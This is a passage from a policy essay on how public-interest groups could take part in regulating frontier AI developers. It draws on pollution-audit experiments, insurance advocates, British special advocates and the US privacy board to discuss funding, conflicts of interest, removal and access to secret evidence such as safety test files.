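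Texas has a more powerful government advocate, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which the legislature established as an independent agency in 1991. It examines insurers' rates and policy wording, can file formal objections, and can join rate hearings as a party. Unlike a volunteer or part-time representative, it has a permanent staff, but it has no members who could vote its head out of office.

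A similar office for frontier AI could employ technical specialists and lend them to groups such as B and C. The Roosevelt Institute favours pairing government advocates with organised citizens' groups, because an office alone could be captured. If both groups relied on the office's analysis, a failure there would also affect both, so each group should keep at least one or two specialists of its own.

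### What random assignment and rechecks achieved in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for paying watchdogs from a neutral fund comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that assigned pollution auditors to factories at random. Since 1996, factories there that could cause heavy pollution have had to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

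Gujarat already had entry tests and rotation for auditors. They had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator, the auditors and the factories still all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Many auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

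1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories paid.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

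Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the limit for particles in smoke. When the colleges checked, 59 percent were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better auditors.

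The fall of 0.21 standard deviations in pollution was nearly all in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them, which is a good argument for giving the public-interest group the right to sue as well as the right to see the evidence.

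The reforms cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They suspect that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

A public-interest group's work is harder to check than an auditor's. A second visit can show whether an auditor's pollution reading was right, but whether a breach was worth a lawsuit is a matter of judgment. A bonus for matching a reviewer's opinion would teach the group to please the reviewer. Random assignment also suits public-interest groups less well than auditors. Two competent auditors should get the same reading, but a privacy group and a safety group would pursue different goals.

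The central pool would work for either, and so would a version of the rechecks. Suppose a group drops 40 complaints in a year, and an outside reviewer re-examines eight of them at random. If the group was wrong to drop five of the 40, there is a 69 percent chance that the reviewer will see at least one of the five. If it wrongly dropped only one, as a favour to the developer, the chance is 20 percent. Rechecks are therefore better at finding a pattern of leniency than a single corrupt decision, though the single decision may matter most.

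### Shares, gifts and later jobs

Rules about staff should start with shares, because the sums are large. A negotiator with $2 million of shares in a developer gains or loses $20,000 if a decision moves the share price by 1 percent. The simplest rule would require everyone working on a case to sell any shares in the developer and its rivals. A former Anthropic employee who isn't yet allowed to sell might have to wait before joining a case, but could train the group's other staff in the meantime.

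The group would lose almost nothing under a ban on accepting meals, travel or speaking fees from the developer. Early access to a model is harder to ban, since the group may need it to do its job. If the law gave every group with a seat the same access, the developer could not offer it as a favour.

Restrictions on later jobs are expensive. Suppose a specialist earns $250,000 a year at the group and could earn $750,000 at a developer. A two-year ban on working for developers would cost a specialist who wanted to switch as much as $1 million. If one in four would otherwise switch, the average cost is $250,000 per specialist. To make up for this over a four-year stay, the group would have to raise every specialist's salary by $62,500 a year, or 25 percent, which comes to $312,500 a year for a team of five.

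The group could reduce the cost by applying the ban only to its lead negotiator and the lawyer who recommends whether to sue. At the same rate, that would cost $125,000 a year. Technical staff could leave freely, because someone else can repeat their tests. They should still have to report any job offer from a developer at once and stop working on that developer's cases.

There is less reason to keep out people who used to work for developers. In the Australian study of regulators, the link between industry recruits and fewer convictions disappeared once other factors were controlled for. Doole and Stephens propose giving such recruits special training and oversight rather than banning them, and allowing them more independence once they have shown good judgement. They also suggest that the staff who deal with companies should not make enforcement decisions. A public-interest group could let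 a committee that never meets the developer decide whether to sue. The committee would be less likely to sympathise with the developer, but it would also know less about what the developer might agree to.

Rules on later employment that cover only developers miss the regulator, which may also hire the group's staff. By October 2008, the former head of the Texas insurance advocate had become the state's commissioner for workers' compensation. Such moves are normal and often useful, but a negotiator who hopes for one has a reason not to embarrass officials.

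The best long-term remedy is to have more experts who don't depend on the industry. Moss and Carpenter report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's suggestion that agencies in complex fields develop careers and training more independent of the companies they regulate. The levy could pay for similar posts in public-interest groups, although it would take years to produce experienced people.

### Who can remove the group

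A group that can't lose its seat risks little by putting its own gain ahead of the public interest, but anyone who can remove a lenient group could also remove a strict one. Ayres and Braithwaite would let the state replace a group that is losing support, but they don't explain how to stop a captured regulator from misusing that power.

The Texas advocate has faced this danger at least twice. In 2008, the staff of the commission that reviews the state's agencies recommended abolishing the office and putting a consumer representative inside the insurance department, the regulator that the office was supposed to challenge. The office's head objected, and the commission declined to support the plan, according to Claims Journal (2008).

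Two years later, the think tank Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Consumers, Competition, and Homeowners’ Insurance* (2010) proposed abolition again. It recommended that the state protect consumers through complaints and enforcement, and do less checking before products reached the market. Abolishing the office and several of the regulator's own functions would save $2.53 million a year and 43.5 full-time posts. The office survived, but the episode shows that an advocate can be threatened on efficiency grounds even when nobody has accused it of wrongdoing.

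Removal should therefore require specific grounds, which the law sets out in advance. Members come first. They should receive a report on every settlement and be able to replace the negotiator without giving up the group's seat. If that fails, a formal review could consider grounds such as these:

| Ground for removal | What an accuser would have to prove | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
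| Hidden income | The group deliberately concealed a payment | A developer makes a scandal of a late form |
| Conflict of interest | Someone worked on a case despite a forbidden tie, and the leaders allowed it | A developer offers a negotiator a job, then reports the conversation |
| No accountability to members | The group withheld reports or held sham elections | An opponent pays people to join and complain |
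| Baseless lawsuits | Courts found several cases to be without merit | A regulator counts every case that the group lost |
| Neglect | The group saw evidence of serious breaches and repeatedly did nothing | A rival developer describes every compromise as neglect |

One dropped complaint should not be enough to prove neglect. Reviews should take place at fixed intervals, so that nobody can start one in response to a lawsuit. An urgent petition between reviews should require strong evidence, and whoever brings a frivolous one should pay the group's costs. Otherwise a developer could exhaust a small group by accusing it of neglect every few months.

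The regulator should be able to present evidence but not to decide on removal. Moss and Carpenter think judges with lifetime tenure may be harder to capture than regulators. They also describe an argument by Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz that a body overseeing many fields is harder to capture than one with a single subject. A court or a general public auditor would fit that description. Neither would know much about frontier AI, but the grounds in the table mostly concern money, elections and conduct, which judges and auditors deal with regularly. The exception is neglect, which they would need independent technical advice to assess.

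A legislature should make these arrangements before anyone holds the seat. Doole and Stephens warn that the people in charge of a heavily captured system are unlikely to consider safeguards seriously, and that any they do adopt will be less effective.

Even a fair removal procedure is slow. If a case takes eighteen months and the developer releases a model every four months, a captured group could keep its seat through four or five releases. The group should nevertheless keep its seat and funding until the court decides, because suspending it earlier would let a developer sideline it with a false accusation. Removal should also take effect only when a replacement is ready, or a regulator could win the case and leave the seat empty. In the meantime, the public's protection depends on a second group that can sue on its own, and no single petition should be able to remove both groups.

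## Keeping the group answerable when the evidence is secret

Most ways of replacing a captured group depend on someone outside the negotiations noticing that it has been captured. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that this is sometimes impossible, and give the example of chemical weapons production. In that industry, a group's leaders might gain access to the regulator's decisions, but secrecy would stop outsiders from effectively challenging the leaders' judgement.

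The first right of tripartism conflicts with secrecy because it gives the regulator's information to all the group's members. Ayres and Braithwaite also want membership to be open to every relevant community. If the consumer federation (B) received a developer's files on those terms, anyone who paid for a subscription, including a rival developer or someone planning an attack, could read them. B would have to limit secret evidence to a few people, and its 400,000 members would have to judge those people without seeing the evidence.

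That weakens contestability, because a challenger must be able to say what the current leaders got wrong. If the evidence is secret, members see only whether the leaders objected to a release. Suppose developers have captured one negotiator in five, captured negotiators never object, and honest ones object only to the one release in ten that warrants it. After six releases without an objection, the chance that the negotiator is captured has risen only from 20 to 32 percent, because an honest negotiator would find nothing to object to in six releases about half the time. Capture would become more likely than not only after 14 releases without an objection, which would take more than four and a half years at one release every four months.

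### How much has to stay secret

Frontier AI is less secret than chemical weapons. Developers sell access to many of their models, so outsiders can test those models after release, although a model's safeguards may hide what it could do without them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still found "systemic opacity" in the industry. It lists safety practices and testing before release among the areas where the public lacks information, and a public-interest group would need to know about both to take part in regulation.

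The information such a group might want falls into three categories:

| Information | Examples | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | The safety framework, summaries of test results | None |
| Trade secrets | Source code, training methods, plans for new models | The developer loses money to a rival |
| Details useful to an attacker | Prompts that defeat the safeguards, weak points in the developer's security | People could get hurt, and nobody can undo the leak |

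Trade secrets need less protection than details useful to an attacker, because a court can order compensation for a stolen trade secret. The group could let all its specialists read trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement. Only the details useful to an attacker justify limiting access to a few people with security clearance (government permission to read secret material, granted after a background check).

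Members can be told much of what they need to know to judge a negotiator without revealing trade secrets or helping an attacker. For example, they could learn how many hours the testers had, whether the testers worked for the developer, and whether the developer changed the test after seeing the first results. The answers might embarrass the developer, but that is a poor reason to keep them secret.

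### What the laws let developers withhold

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish only when necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity, or to comply with another law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The law gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a redaction.

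The secrecy rules are stricter for models that a developer uses internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made the developer publish its risk assessments for these models, but the final law requires only confidential summaries, as the California Legislature explains. The developer sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and only officials with a specific need may read them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and so are reports of safety incidents. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies involved.

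Another version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. The auditors might have compared the redacted documents with the originals. The law that passed only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. The Act's preamble adds national security, legal proceedings and classified information (European Commission, *Recital 167*). If the EU created a third seat for a public-interest group, these duties would probably bind the group, so its negotiators could not simply tell members what they had read. Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people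 who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A negotiator who disclosed a concealed breach might be able to rely on this exception, but she would be taking a legal risk.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies. Regulators may demand information only where it is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access merely by asserting that information is confidential. The critique appeared a year before the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so it is a warning about how the text could work for those models, not evidence of how it has worked. A legislature could reduce the risk by making developers justify each claim of secrecy to someone independent.

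### Special advocates in British courts

British courts have faced a similar problem since a 1997 law introduced special advocates in immigration cases involving national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads secret evidence against a person and argues on that person's behalf. The two can talk freely until the advocate reads the evidence. After that, they generally can't discuss the case without the court's permission, so the advocate can't ask the person whether the evidence has an innocent explanation.

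In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects restricted on the basis of secret evidence must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the details stay secret. Even so, in 2011 a large group of special advocates told the government that hearings with secret evidence were inherently unfair.

A public-interest group could borrow two practices from this system. Its members could give their negotiators questions before the negotiators opened the file, and receive its gist afterwards.

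### A cleared watchdog with one member left

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a government body whose members can read classified files. Its work includes overseeing surveillance under Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The board has helped to uncover violations, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's 2023 report, for example, described how the FBI had improperly searched the collected data for information about Americans.

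The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business, but it has twice shrunk to one. In 2017, departures left one member, who could not open new investigations or hold public meetings, according to POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate*. In 2025, President Donald Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving one Republican.

Two of the three sued and won in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, then suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents can freely fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In November, James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy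 and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the board's case could affect other agencies. An appeals court panel was also weighing the removal of members of two obscure boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the board's staff kept working. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) appeared on 2 April without a board vote, under rules that a full board had adopted in 2024. It concluded from figures for April to November 2024 that the FBI was now following the rules in 98.5 percent of its searches for Americans' information. It also raised the concern that agents might be searching too little. The White House, the agencies concerned and Congress received a much more detailed classified version.

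Civil liberties groups dismissed the report. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said it "should not be taken seriously", because it was the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties. The critics could not read the classified evidence, so they attacked the board's makeup. The staff may well have been right, since the Justice Department's inspector general had also found a large improvement in 2025.

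However, sixteen days before the report came out, the secret court that reviews the programme had issued its own ruling. A US senator says the court "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The ruling is still secret, so the public can't tell whether it contradicts the staff report or concerns something else.

The board's experience is a reason to clear several people with different views. One who disagrees with the others can say so publicly without revealing the evidence. A president can't fire the leaders of a private group, but the government could withdraw their clearance or refuse it to the strictest candidates. If B had three people who could interpret safety tests and the government cleared only one, nobody else in B could correct that person's mistakes. The law should set a deadline for clearance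 decisions and let specialists appeal refusals to a judge.

### One disputed test under four arrangements

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires tighter security for any model that can complete at least half of a set of biological tasks. The developer reports that its new model completed 15 of 40, or 37.5 percent. B's two cleared negotiators read the file and accept that the model is below the threshold.

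The file also shows that the set originally had 50 tasks. The developer dropped ten because it considered them badly written, and the model had completed all ten. With them included, the model would have scored 25 out of 50, exactly the threshold. The developer may have had good reasons, but the negotiators should have questioned the change.

In the simplest arrangement, the negotiators report only their conclusion. B's members can then check that 37.5 percent is below the published threshold, but they can't learn about the ten tasks. A list of questions set in advance would help a great deal. If members had asked whether the developer changed the test after seeing any results, the negotiators could have answered "yes, it dropped ten tasks" without telling an attacker anything useful. A dishonest negotiator could still lie, but it is easier to prove later that a written answer was false than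 that a judgement was poor.

A second cleared group, such as the civil-liberties group (C), could read the same file. If each group has a 40 percent chance of overlooking the dropped tasks and they work separately, there is a 16 percent chance that both will. If C relies on B's summary, the chance returns to 40 percent. C could also announce that it disagreed with B, and B's members would then know to ask their negotiators for an explanation.

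Publishing the secret file after a delay would let everyone check the negotiators' work. But if the file stayed secret for two years, the developer might have released six more models, and the negotiators might have left. Delayed publication can still make negotiators more careful if they value their reputations and the file is actually published.

The surveillance court's ruling shows that a legal deadline does not guarantee publication. The government had 180 days to release the ruling, according to a lawsuit by the privacy organisation EPIC, and that deadline passed on 13 September 2026. EPIC requested the ruling in October. The intelligence office agreed to handle the request quickly but then stopped replying, and EPIC sued on 24 November. Rijo points out that Congress is deciding whether to renew the surveillance law while the public still has not seen the ruling.

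For AI, the developer could deposit the file with a court when the group makes its decision. The court would publish it on the due date unless someone persuaded a judge to extend the secrecy. The biological tasks might need to stay secret much longer, because they could remain useful to an attacker after the model was obsolete. SB 53's five-year limit on keeping unredacted documents would be too short for such cases.

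Finally, a judge or an inspector could read the withheld file and tell members whether the negotiators' answers were true. A judge could easily confirm that the developer had dropped ten tasks, but would need a technical adviser to decide whether the tasks were badly written. Having someone argue against the developer would also help. According to PCLOB, the surveillance court must now hear from outside advisers, called amici curiae, in every yearly review of the Section 702 programme. The reviewer should not be the AI regulator, which may have accepted the same claim. Reviewing every decision might be too slow, but random checks, like those for dropped complaints, could easily miss a single bad one.

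The four arrangements would expose different errors:

| Error | Conclusions only | Second cleared group | Release after two years | Judge or inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's negotiators ignore the dropped tasks | Hidden | Probably found | Found late | Found if the reviewer checks this decision |
| The testers had too little time | Hidden | Found if C has its own specialists | Found late | Found with a technical adviser |
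| B and C both trust a test that measures the wrong thing | Hidden | Hidden | Outside experts may find it late | An independent adviser may find it |
| The developer left a worse result out of the file | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Found only by searching the company's own records |

A legislature should start with the list of questions and the second group, because both can expose a mistake before the model is released. Delayed publication and random reviews would then make it riskier for either group to be careless or to do the developer a favour.

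None of this helps much if the developer leaves a result out of the file. An inspector with the power to search the company might find it, but an employee is more likely to know that it exists. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers partly because they can reveal what developers don't disclose. SB 53 lets the state pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it exempts the reports from the public records law and doesn't provide for sending them to a public-interest group. If the law entitled the cleared negotiators to copies with the employees' names removed, they could compare the developer's file with what its staff had reported.
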